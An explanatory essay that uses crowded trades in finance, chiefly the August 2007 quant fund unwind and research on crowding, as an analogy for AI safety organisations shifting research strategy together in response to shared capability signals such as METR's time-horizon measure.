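# What crowded trades in finance teach about research strategy in AI safety

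## What a crowded trade is, and what is compared with it

A crowded trade is an investment position held by so many similar investors that their own trades move its price against them. Each investor may have chosen it independently and for good reasons. But if some of them have to sell, their selling lowers the price for the others, who may then have to sell too. Something like this seems to have happened in August 2007 to a group of quant funds, which choose their holdings using statistical models. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) tentatively attributes the funds' losses to the sudden sale of one or more large portfolios that resembled the rest.

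AI safety organisations share some of investors' circumstances. Many of them follow the same measurements of AI progress, read the same forecasts and depend on a small number of funders. If a new result persuades them that powerful AI is closer than they had thought, they may all drop slow research for quick research within a few months. This would be correlated switching, in which several organisations change strategy together because they respond to the same cause. Switching may be right if the result is sound, but it may also leave the field with many copies of one programme and nobody working on the alternatives. The field would then have lost strategic diversity, which is the degree to which its programmes rest on different assumptions and would fail in different circumstances.

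### One small fund

Suppose a fund has $25 million from its investors. Its managers borrow another $75 million and buy $100 million of shares that they expect to do well. These shares are the fund's long position, which gains when their prices rise. Leverage is total holdings divided by the investors' own money, so the fund has 4 times leverage. The managers also take a short position by borrowing $100 million of other shares from a broker and selling them. They must later buy these shares back to return them, so the short position gains if their prices fall.

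With equal amounts on the two sides, a general rise or fall in the market hardly affects the fund. If every share rises by 5%, the long side makes $5 million and the short side loses $5 million. Traders call such a fund market-neutral, though strictly both sides must also respond equally to the market. The fund earns the difference between the two sides' returns, so if the shares it owns do 2% better than the shares it has sold short, it makes $2 million.

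A gain of $2 million is a return of 2% on $100 million of the investors' own money, and 8% on $25 million. These figures are from Khandani and Lo, who count both long and short positions when they measure leverage. This example does the same, so $200 million of positions on $25 million is leverage of 8 times. Leverage magnifies losses just as much, so a gap of 2% in the wrong direction loses the investors 8% of their money.

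If the long side then falls by 2.5% and the short side rises by 2.5%, the fund loses $5 million and has $20 million left, while its positions still add up to $200 million. Its leverage has risen from 8 to 10 without any trading. If the lender allows no more than 8, it makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral. The managers can ask their investors for another $5 million, which is hard in a bad week, or they can cut the positions to $160 million, which is 8 times $20 million. If they cut, a $5 million loss has forced $40 million of trades. For a fund already at its limit, the forced trading equals the loss multiplied by the limit, in this case eight.

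Trades of that size have market impact, the price change that an investor causes by buying or selling. The managers sell shares they own, which pushes those prices down, and buy back shares they have shorted, which pushes those prices up. Both movements cause losses on the fund's remaining positions. If prices move 1% against the fund on each side, the remaining $160 million of positions loses another $1.6 million, which is 8% of the $20 million, and the lender calls again. An unwind is the closing of a set of positions in this way, usually quickly. A fire sale is a forced sale at prices below what a patient seller would get.

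Selling can move prices a lot even when investors don't rush to exit. Value strategies favour shares that look cheap against measures such as a company's book value. *Radical Complexity* (Bouchaud, 2021) roughly estimates that if investors withdrew $250 billion from these strategies over a year, a typical market-neutral value portfolio would lose about 20% through price impact alone.

### What makes the trade crowded

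A second fund can be forced to sell too, even if neither fund knows that the other exists. Suppose it holds the same shares, with the same $25 million of capital and the same limit from its lender. It has sold nothing, but the 1% shift on each side still costs it $2 million. Its leverage rises from 8 to about 8.7, so its managers must cut $16 million of positions, trading the same shares in the same direction as the first fund.

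Bouchaud calls a trade crowded when investors on one side are more prone to act in sync than investors on the other. The definition depends on how investors behave because every buyer has a seller, so by size alone the opposite trade would be just as crowded. On this view the most crowded trade is owning shares, which has paid well over the long run despite crashes. So investors are not necessarily wrong to hold something just because many others hold it too.

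*Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2020) describes two costs of crowding besides crashes. Returns shrink because more competitors chase the same mispricing, and trading becomes more expensive because similar funds send orders in the same direction at the same time. To measure crowding, Volpati and colleagues calculated the daily trades of a standard momentum strategy, which buys recent winners and sells recent losers, and compared them with the actual balance of buying and selling in about 1,600 US stocks. The correlation was only about 1%, but it had grown since 2012, and the strategy was barely profitable after estimated trading costs.

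### Safety organisations and what they can switch between

A safety organisation is a research group, policy group, public programme or company team working to reduce risks from advanced AI. One example is METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. The research institute RAND has a Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which advises on policy. Britain runs an AI Security Institute, and the United States runs a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026, Singapore convened the meeting that produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an attempt to steer public and private money towards shared priorities. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced models, have their own safety teams.

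These organisations can choose from a wide range of work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, lists dozens of technical research agendas. Some involve training current models to behave better, monitoring their written reasoning, or testing them for dangerous abilities. Others are theoretical. Researchers in agent foundations, for example, try to define notions such as agency and optimisation in exact mathematical terms, hoping this will help with systems far stronger than today's. The survey leaves out policy, where the range of work is at least as wide. A briefing on a bill may take weeks, while setting up a new regulator or reaching an international agreement may take many years.

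The longer a research programme takes, the more its value depends on when powerful AI arrives. Suppose a theory programme needs eight years to yield anything usable, and its leaders put the chance of powerful AI within eight years at 40%. The work then has a 60% chance of being ready in time. If new evidence raises the 40% to 80%, that chance drops to 20%, a third of what it was, even though the theory is no worse. A six-month project on current models would lose very little from the same change in forecast.

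One response is to have safety measures ready whenever advanced AI arrives. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a broad range of arrival dates as plausible, and concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach they could put in place if advanced AI came soon. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar plan for a single research programme. In the near term, the programme would fine-tune an existing model to serve as a guardrail, while a slower project is meant to offer much stronger guarantees.

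An earlier argument for variety concerned researchers' assumptions more than dates. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called for different teams to work under different assumptions. A central one was whether future AI would resemble present systems. Researchers who expect a resemblance tend to run experiments on existing systems, while those who do not assume it lean towards deriving safety from first principles. Krakovna thought the controversial theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was quite useful because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. On this reasoning, the value of a research programme, like that of a crowded trade, depends partly on what everyone else is doing.

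### The signals they watch

AI timelines are probability estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, and they vary greatly with the level chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates had moved earlier since 2022, the first by 13 years and the second by 48.

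A capability signal is public evidence about AI progress that may change timelines, such as a benchmark result or a new forecast. In autumn 2026, for example, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

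The signal that people cite most is probably METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then run the AI on the tasks and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the horizon, the chance of success has the form

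p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A model with a horizon of two hours therefore succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish in minutes, and the figure applies to the kinds of task in the test, which are mostly software.

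Horizons have grown quickly, but single measurements should be treated with some caution. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR had measured one new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the guess much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

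The trend in AI time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

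Forecasters still rely on the measure. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, admit its flaws but call it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting the same chart. Sarma and colleagues would prefer to use several imperfect indicators together, including private benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They also want much more frequent monitoring, "closer to quantitative finance" than to ordinary technology forecasting. This is sensible if AI is advancing quickly, but it could also put safety organisations in a position more like that of the quant funds, with many people reacting quickly to the same numbers.

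### Where the two sides match

| In a market | In AI safety | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | Research programme | Nobody can state its value on a given day |
| Investor's capital | Staff and grants | A theorist does not convert into an engineer as shares convert into cash |
| Lender | Funder | A grant is not a loan, and a funder more often declines to renew than demands money back |
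| Selling | Reassigning staff | It can take months, and no buyer takes over the work |
| Continuously quoted price | None | Publications, grants and expert opinion are slow and partial substitutes |

The most serious gap in the comparison is that research has no market price. Prices spread losses between funds. When the small fund sells, the second fund loses money in the same minute, though nothing has changed at the companies whose shares they hold. When a safety organisation closes a theory programme, no other group takes a similar loss. Another group's theory work may even become more useful, since fewer people are now doing it. But prices also bring buyers back once shares have fallen too far, and a funder has no comparable number to show when an abandoned line of research has become especially worth funding.

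Research also has no short positions. Someone who thinks a fashionable programme is overrated can argue against it, but cannot sell it short and profit if it disappoints. Nor does research have trading records like those in which Volpati and colleagues found the 1% correlation, so evidence that safety organisations move together has to come from publications, hiring and public announcements.

The comparison is therefore an argument by analogy, not an established finding. Each mechanism has to be checked separately, by asking what it needs in order to work in markets, whether AI safety has it, and whether the mechanism therefore carries over, changes form or fails. The small fund's forced sale, for instance, needs a lender who can call in the loan, a price that falls when the fund sells, and other funds with the same holdings. AI safety has no such price. If several organisations lose their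 funding together, that may do a great deal of harm, but the harm will have to spread in some other way.

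## The quant losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quant funds in the industry's history reported record losses. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Most of these funds held listed shares, with long and short positions of similar size, whereas the trouble in financial markets that summer was in American subprime mortgages. The US stock market even rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, when the heavy losses began. On the Friday, most of the price movements that had hurt the funds reversed.

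Hedge funds keep their positions secret and their brokers keep clients' records confidential, so Khandani and Lo had to work from public data. They used daily share prices in their 2007 paper and added records of individual trades in a second paper a year later. They warn in both papers that their conclusions are tentative and rest on indirect evidence.

### A simulated fund

Their main instrument was a contrarian strategy, which buys recent losers and sells recent winners short. Every day it compares each share's return on the previous day with the average for all shares. If *R_i* is the return on share *i*, *R_m* is the average and *N* is the number of shares, the position in share *i* is

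w_i = −(R_i − R_m) / N

A share that did 3 percentage points worse than average becomes a long position, and one that did 3 points better becomes a short position of the same size. The positions add up to zero.

The strategy makes money when prices that have jumped or dropped move part of the way back. They often do, because a large seller can push a price down temporarily, and whoever buys from that seller earns a profit for holding the shares until the price recovers. Market-makers, the traders who stand ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers, profit from the same effect. The strategy loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction. If someone sells a large portfolio over several days, the same shares fall day after day, and a contrarian trader keeps buying them too early. An unexplained run of losses in the simulation therefore suggests that someone is liquidating a large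 portfolio.

In 1995 the strategy returned an average of 1.38% a day before trading costs, which would have been high because it traded nearly 4,800 stocks. The average fell to 0.57% by 1998, 0.15% by 2006 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Khandani and Lo attributed the decline to competition, better trading technology and calmer markets, among other things. Large amounts of money still flowed in, and the average equity fund of the relevant types in their hedge-fund database grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007.

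Managers could make up for the lower returns by borrowing. US rules normally limit a fund to leverage of 2, counting long and short positions together. To match what the strategy earned at that leverage in 1998, a fund in year *t* needed leverage of

L_t = 2 × (average daily return in 1998) / (average daily return in year t)

This comes to about 8 for 2006 and 9 for 2007. Calm markets made such borrowing look safe because managers usually estimated risk from past volatility.

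The formula gives how much funds would have needed to borrow, and outsiders do not know how much most of them did borrow. But Khandani and Lo describe leverage of 4 to 10 as quite common among such funds, and the Los Angeles Times' *Wall St. humbled by hedge funds* reported that one Goldman fund had borrowed six times the money it raised from investors. Restraint would have been hard to organise, because any manager could have broken an agreement to borrow less and shown better returns than the rest.

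### Five days of returns

The simulation reproduces the funds' bad week quite well. The table shows the simulation's daily returns at the ordinary leverage of 2 and at the leverage of 8 that Khandani and Lo thought realistic, alongside those of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

| August 2007 | Contrarian strategy, leverage 2 | Contrarian strategy, leverage 8 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
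| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

At leverage of 8, the strategy lost about a quarter of its capital between Tuesday and Thursday. That was a loss of about seven standard deviations, based on the strategy's volatility in 2006. *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010) puts the probability of such a loss at 1.3 in a trillion if returns follow a normal distribution. The loss is therefore better evidence that returns don't follow a normal distribution than that the strategy was unlucky.

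Khandani and Lo also ran the strategy through August and September 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund that traded mostly in bonds, collapsed. Forced selling spread through the bond markets but barely affected the strategy's returns. Khandani and Lo suggest this was because fewer firms in 1998 traded both bonds and shares in this way, less money was invested in such share strategies, and the funds borrowed less. All three had changed by 2007, so the comparison cannot show how much each one mattered.

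### From July to the rebound

Daily returns are too coarse to show when the selling started. For their second paper, Khandani and Lo built five portfolios, each based on a measure that quant managers commonly used. Three of the measures assess value by comparing a company's book value, earnings or cash flow with its market price. The fourth, price momentum, is a share's return over the past year, excluding the latest month. The fifth, earnings momentum, is the growth in quarterly earnings since a year earlier, relative to how much that growth usually varies. For each measure, they ranked the companies in the S&P 1500, a broader US index, and divided them into tenths. They simulated buying $1 of the top tenth and selling short $1 of the bottom tenth.

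From the start of July, the three value portfolios drifted down while the two momentum portfolios rose. That could have been an ordinary change in what investors wanted to own. To test for liquidation, Khandani and Lo looked at turnover, the fraction of a company's shares that changed hands in a day. A fund closing such a portfolio must sell the top tenth and buy back the bottom tenth, so both ends of the ranking should trade unusually heavily. They fitted

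turnover_i = c + Σ_f d_f × |D_if − 5.5| + error

where *D_if* is the tenth, from 1 to 10, in which measure *f* places company *i*, and the sum runs over the five measures. Before July, the rankings had never explained more than 5% of the variation in turnover between companies. They explained more than 10% in early August. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange had also swollen to about 2.9 billion shares a day in the last full week of July, against a more normal 1.9 billion after the crisis.

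To date the selling more exactly, they applied a faster contrarian strategy to about 805 million trades made between July and September. Every five minutes, the strategy bought the tenth of shares that had just done worst and sold short the tenth that had just done best. Between 10:45 and 11:30 on the morning of Wednesday 1 August, portfolios built on book value and earnings fell while the other three gained a little. Somebody was probably closing a portfolio that favoured the first two measures and bet against the rest.

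A longer unwind, centred on financial companies, began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until about one in the afternoon. Shares of Radian, a mortgage insurer, opened at $23.27, fell as low as $17.44 and closed at $23.23. Radian's shares were volatile that summer for reasons specific to the company, but the example shows that closing prices can hide large moves within a day. The daily strategy made money that Monday, and Khandani and Lo's first paper had dated the losses from Tuesday. But the five-minute strategy lost money that day, its first losing day across all shares in the data.

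The selling continued on Tuesday, and on Wednesday 8 August the five-minute strategy lost money in companies of every size and every industry group. Its average loss per trade was about twelve times the standard deviation for July. Price momentum, which had held up until then, also collapsed. A fund running that portfolio at leverage of 8 would have lost about 31% of its capital in two days.

Khandani and Lo think that market-makers made Wednesday and Thursday worse by leaving. Official market-makers had a duty to keep trading, but by 2007 hedge funds did much of the same work and could stop whenever they liked. To show what these traders faced, Khandani and Lo derived the expected profit from holding a contrarian portfolio for *q* days. In simplified form it is

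profit(q) ≈ (1 − θ^q)/2 − k × ρ(1 − ρ^q)/(1 − ρ)

The first term is the reward for waiting while individual prices recover, and *θ*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly they recover. The second is the loss from a trend that many shares have in common, where *ρ* measures how far the trend carries over from one day to the next and *k* measures its strength. With the paper's illustrative values of *θ* = 0.5 and *k* = 3.125, and with *ρ* at 0.1, a trader expects to lose 0.06 over one day but to gain 0.14 over five, in units of the variance of the individual price disturbances. So in a common sell-off, a market-maker makes money only by being able to wait. The data for that week fit this pattern. A contrarian portfolio set up at Wednesday's close lost 3.99% the next day but was up 8.20% after five days.

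The evidence that market-makers left is weaker. Losses were far larger on Wednesday and Thursday than earlier in the week, but the five measures, except for price momentum, explained turnover no better, so heavier selling of those portfolios is not an obvious explanation for the larger losses. The price impact of a trade also jumped, as expected when fewer traders are willing to take the other side, but not until Friday, two days after market-makers supposedly left.

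The rebound also came on Friday 10 August, when all five portfolios rose. By Monday evening, each was within 2% of its value on Wednesday morning. Khandani and Lo think the sellers may have finished, or investors with spare cash may have noticed the bargains. Unwinding on a smaller scale seems to have continued until the end of the year.

### The unwind hypothesis and its rivals

Khandani and Lo explain these events with what they call the unwind hypothesis. The owner of a large market-neutral portfolio closes it quickly, which moves prices against other managers who hold similar positions because they rank the same companies by similar measures. Some of them cut their positions because they have reached a loss limit or their lenders insist, and the losses spread as they did from the small fund to the second one. The broad market hardly moves, because the funds buy about as much as they sell.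 Prices recover when the funds stop closing positions.

Several details are consistent with many funds selling similar positions at the same time. In the first paper's simulation, the strategy lost 8% to 9% over the three days in some groups of mid-sized companies, at leverage of 2, but made money in the smallest tenth of companies. Large contrarian funds probably concentrated on mid-sized companies, since the smallest shares are hard to trade in bulk and the largest offered little profit. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (Pedersen, 2009) tracks a different portfolio, which combined value and momentum in large companies, from 3 to 14 August, and compares it with the price path that a theoretical model predicts when everyone sells at once. *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (2016) compares hedge funds' reported holdings and finds that their purchases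 were unusually similar at the end of September 2007. That was almost two months after the losses, so the reports cannot show what each fund held that week in August.

The managers mostly blamed crowding as well. Goldman mentioned an increase in overlapping trades in a statement included in ProgramBusiness' *Goldman Sachs Hedge Fund Includes C.V. Starr and Others* (2007). The Los Angeles Times reported that AQR Capital Management, one of the largest quant firms, told clients the cause was "a strategy getting too crowded" and had nothing to do with its models. Crowding reflects less badly on managers than a faulty model does, so they had an interest in blaming it, but the rebound supports their explanation.

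The prices, the trades and some of the losses are public, and they strongly suggest that there was a large liquidation. Who sold first, and why, is still unknown. Peter Muller, who ran Morgan Stanley's quant trading group, heard rumours that unknown investors were trading giant positions like his own, according to Patterson and Raghavan's Wall Street Journal article *How Market Turmoil* (2007). In their first paper, Khandani and Lo assumed that some people in the industry knew what had happened. A year later, they thought that even those directly involved might not have understood all of it.

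The usual guess is that a firm with losses on mortgages needed cash and sold its shares because it could not easily sell anything else. This would explain how trouble in mortgages reached funds that did not own any. Khandani and Lo also consider that nobody may have been forced to sell. Several managers, worried by the news from the credit markets, might each have decided at the start of August to borrow less, without knowing how many others held the same positions. Khandani and Lo cannot determine from their price and volume data which explanation is right. The difference matters for AI safety because the second explanation does not require a lender to call in a loan, only several organisations to read the same news and take the same sensible precaution.

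An investment strategist quoted by Patterson and Raghavan had a rival explanation. He or she thought that brokers had cut credit to investors who had sold weak companies short, which forced them to buy the shares back and drove up the prices. This could have set off the same chain of losses, and it may describe how the short positions were unwound. A lasting change in what value or momentum shares were worth is a less plausible explanation. It could explain the slow decline of value shares in July, but not why prices fell for three days and mostly recovered on the fourth.

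### Those who cut and those who held on

Newspapers and trade publications reported losses for several well-known funds. The dates differ, and some of the figures came from anonymous sources.

| Fund | Early August 2007 | Later in the month |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Institutional Equities | Down 8.7% by 8 August | Expected to end August flat or up |
| AQR Global Stock Selection High Volatility | Down 12.5% by 10 August | Down 3.5% by 27 August |
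| Highbridge Statistical Market Neutral | Down about 7.2% by 9 August | Down about 2.7% by 27 August |
| Highbridge Statistical Opportunities | Down about 18% | Recovering, no figure given |
| Goldman Sachs Global Equity Opportunities | Lost about 30% in one week | Up about 12% from its low |
| Tykhe Capital's largest fund | Down about 20% | No figure given |

The two Highbridge funds show how borrowing increased losses. de Sa'Pinto (2007), writing for the trade publication HedgeWorld at the end of August, describes them as similar except that Statistical Opportunities used leverage and was closed to the general public. It lost more than twice as much as the other fund. After losing 30%, the Goldman fund needed to gain 43% to recover, so its later gain of 12% still left it more than a fifth below where it had started. Goldman and a few outside investors put $3 billion into the fund while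 it was reducing its debts. Viniar insisted that this was an investment opportunity and not a rescue.

In the simulation, a fund's loss for the week depended heavily on what its managers did on Thursday evening. Suppose a fund began the week with $100 million and ran the contrarian strategy at leverage of 8. If its managers kept $800 million of positions throughout, they lost only 1.7% over the week. By Thursday, however, their capital had shrunk to about $75 million and their leverage had risen to nearly 11, so they needed a very patient lender. If they adjusted their positions every day to keep leverage at 8, they lost 5.5%. If they then halved their leverage before Friday's rebound, they lost almost 15%, and if they sold everything on Thursday evening, they lost almost 24%. These figures exclude trading costs.

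Muller's group at Morgan Stanley lost roughly $500 million between the last week of July and 9 August, according to Patterson and Raghavan. For the whole quarter, Morgan Stanley reported losses of about $480 million in quantitative strategies across several groups. Euromoney's *Morgan Stanley takes hedge fund hit* explains that managers had already reduced their positions when the strategies began to recover, so they gained less from the rebound. Investors withdrew around $350 million from Highbridge's fund for the general public during August, and those who left near the low also missed the recovery.

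de Sa'Pinto thought that the managers who had kept faith in their strategies were the ones who came back most strongly. Renaissance had told its investors that it remained confident in its system, and AQR's largest hedge fund took in more money than it paid out. But firms with loyal investors and patient lenders could afford to keep faith, so the comparison probably owes something to their finances as well as to their judgement. It also leaves out any fund that held on and collapsed. And cutting did not always prevent a recovery: AHL Diversified, a Man Group fund that follows price trends in futures and currencies, reduced its positions and still narrowed its loss for the month from 6.9% to 2.8%. On the Thursday evening, nobody could be sure that the selling was over.

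### Whether the models had failed

Khandani and Lo do not think the relationships that made these strategies profitable had broken down. They imagine a fund that buys every share with an odd identification number and sells short every share with an even one, a rule nobody would expect to predict anything. If several large funds followed this rule and one of them suddenly sold out, the others would lose money, and their losses would grow with the size and speed of the sale. Funds lost money in August 2007 because their positions closely resembled those of the funds that were selling, regardless of how good their models were.

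The risk models failed because managers estimated the danger from past prices, which came from years when funds like theirs had not all sold at once. More history would not have helped much, as *WARNING* points out, because markets and the economy keep changing. As more money followed the strategy, and more of it was borrowed, past prices became a worse guide to what would happen if everyone tried to sell. A fund's risk had come to depend on its competitors' positions and debts, which it could not see.

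The trading strategies recovered quickly. The simulated contrarian strategy had made money fairly steadily in 2007 before the crisis, apart from a small dip in July, and its upward trend seemed to continue afterwards. The five-minute version was making money again from 14 August at nearly its old rate. Investors, however, shunned quant funds for years, and money did not return to quant share strategies in large amounts until 2013, according to Institutional Investor's *The next quant meltdown*.

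## How separate organisations come to hold the same strategy

The funds that lost money together in August 2007 had not agreed to hold the same shares. Fund managers work hard to differ from their competitors, but *Trading in Crowded Markets* (2025) notes that they often build portfolios on correlated signals, and so they end up with similar holdings. It is less obvious why more funds keep joining a crowded trade. Each new fund makes the trade less profitable for the others, and one might expect managers to notice and look elsewhere before the trade becomes dangerous.

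### Trading without an anchor

Stein (2009) argued in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* that in many strategies a trader cannot tell how many others are making the same trade. This matters less when the strategy has an anchor, an independent estimate of what the asset is worth. If shares in one company trade at $100 on one exchange and $104 on another, traders buy the cheaper shares and sell the more expensive ones short until the gap closes. They don't need to know how many others are making the trade, because they can all see the gap shrink.

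A momentum strategy has no anchor, since its rule is to buy what has gone up. Suppose news raises a company's value from $100 to $110 a share. Some investors read the news at once, and their buying takes the price to $105. Momentum traders haven't read it, but they know from experience that after a rise of $5, another $5 usually follows. They all place orders at the same moment, and each order adds 50 cents to the price they all pay. Ten traders would take the price to $110.

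In four cases out of five, however, only six traders turn up. The price reaches $108, and they each make $2 a share when slower investors catch up with the news. In the fifth case 26 turn up, the price reaches $118, and they each lose $8 a share when it falls back. The average number of traders is ten, which is the right number, and the average profit is

0.8 × $2 − 0.2 × $8 = 0

so nobody has a reason to join or leave. Yet the number is wrong every time. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how entry can be right on average and still produce an occasional large loss. They also show that clever traders have a mixed effect on prices. Without them, the price would have been $5 too low until the slower investors caught up. With them, it is usually $2 too low and sometimes $8 too high. To anyone who follows the rule mechanically, $118 looks like a stronger trend.

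Some danger remains even with an anchor. Value investors have a rough one in book value or earnings, but value portfolios still lost money in the summer of 2007. A manager can tell that a share is cheap but not how many of its other owners have borrowed to buy it.

### The cost each fund puts on the rest

Bouchaud raises a puzzle about momentum. If buying pushes prices up, extra momentum traders should strengthen the trends they follow, so up to a point crowding might help them. But the extra trading cost when similar funds send their orders together, which the researchers call co-impact, consumes the profit. Even a manager who trades in small amounts pays it.

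Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Penalize the Common Trade*, show why managers tolerate this. In their model, *N* funds see the same signal, which promises a return of *a* on each unit held. Every unit that any fund holds lowers the return for all of them by *L*, which covers both price impact and expected losses in a liquidation. Fund *i* chooses its holding *x_i* to maximise

a x_i − L x_i (x_1 + … + x_N) − (h/2) x_i²

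where *h* measures its dislike of risk. The fund takes account of how its purchases lower its own return, but ignores what they do to the other funds. If each fund chooses for itself, it holds

x = a / (h + L(N + 1))

whereas the holding that would be best for the funds as a group is

x = a / (h + 2LN)

With ten funds, *a* and *h* equal to 1 and *L* equal to 0.1, each fund holds 0.476 units, though 0.333 would be best for the funds as a group. If they all cut back to 0.333, each would be about 22% better off by the model's measure of profit minus risk, but a fund that cut back alone would be worse off. As the number of funds grows, their total holding approaches twice the best level.

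These funds know exactly how many competitors they have. Publishing everybody's positions would therefore help with Stein's problem but not with this one, because the managers would see that a trade was crowded and join it anyway.

It is harder to say how large the cost is in practice. Volpati and colleagues estimated that a standard momentum strategy was barely profitable, using two correlations: about 0.2% between its trades and the day's returns, and about 0.1% between its holdings and returns. On their assumptions, trading costs equal half the first figure, which almost exactly cancels the second. They found that other versions of momentum were much less crowded and still profitable. The estimate depends on a simple model of trading costs, and they could not fully reconcile their correlations with what researchers know about price impact.

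### Measuring a crowd

Investors would like to know how crowded a trade is before it goes wrong, and researchers have looked for signs in holdings, returns and orders. Holdings are the most direct evidence. van Kralingen, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2020), in *Crowded trades, market clustering, and price instability*, went a step further and used the actual trades of about 50 Dutch banks and investment firms. For each share, they took every pair of firms that traded it in a given month and counted how many other securities both firms also traded. Busy firms will overlap by chance, so they compared the total with what they would expect if each firm traded as many securities as it really did, and each security had as many traders, but the links were otherwise random:

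clustering = (observed overlap / expected overlap) − 1

A value of zero means no more overlap than chance, and 0.3 means 30% more.

Researchers can use share returns to look for crowded trades when investors keep their holdings secret. In *Comomentum*, Lou and Polk (2022) measured how closely the shares that a momentum strategy would trade move together, after removing movements they share with the market and other common influences. If the companies have little else in common, unusual co-movement suggests that the same people are trading their shares. Momentum profits tended to reverse later when this co-movement was high, as in the case of the 26 traders, but not when it was low.

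Volpati and colleagues counted a trade as a purchase if it took place above the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. By this count, purchases were slightly rarer when a momentum strategy should have been buying. This is probably because momentum managers post an offer to buy and wait for an impatient seller to accept it, so the trade is counted as a sale. A separate database of institutional orders, which records what the client wanted to do, showed the expected link. For value strategies and strategies that favour small companies, the results were too noisy to show whether crowding had grown.

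Researchers disagree about whether crowding predicts trouble. Brown, Howard and Lundblad used hedge funds' reported holdings to link crowding to extreme losses. The shares most crowded with hedge funds fell further when the hedge fund industry was in distress. Van Kralingen and colleagues found that shares with more clustered trading had more extreme price movements, but the link was more consistent for sudden rises than for sudden falls, where it appeared only during financial turmoil. They argue that clustering causes the instability, partly because the link disappears for shares that trade mostly between foreign firms. This offers limited support because their data leave out trades between two foreign firms, so their measure of clustering would work badly for those shares anyway.

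Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke found no evidence that crowding by institutions leads to momentum crashes. They argue that a crowd need not produce a crash, because traders who allow for the effect of one another's buying will hold back. A trader who suspects that other traders caused most of a very large rise can buy less after it. Both sets of findings may be right, because hedge funds often borrow, while institutions as a whole include pension funds and mutual funds that mostly do not. The same overlap is probably more dangerous among investors who can be forced to sell.

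### Different labels, the same losses

Hedge funds describe themselves by method. Fundamental long-short funds employ analysts who study companies, systematic (or quant) funds are a second group, and multi-strategy funds divide their money among many teams that are supposed to be independent. Goldman Sachs, a broker to hedge funds, found that from the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025 these three groups had never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. In 2026 it happened on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October. The figures come from *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), an article on the trade site HedgeCo.Net that draws on Reuters' reporting.

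A fourth such day soon followed on 22 October, when fundamental funds lost 1.4%, systematic funds 1.3% and multi-strategy funds 1.9%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer broadest daily losses since Covid as tech stocks tumble*. Reuters' *Trend hedge funds saw worst week since 2024 as AI stocks fell* (2026) reported that the week was also the worst in two years for trend-following funds.

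The common exposure was to AI. AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026) describes the mid-October losses as a sharp unwind of AI bets as investors increasingly doubted that AI spending would pay off soon. Bruno Schneller of Erlen Capital Management told Reuters that much of the industry had been "trading the same underlying theme" in portfolios that looked very different on paper.

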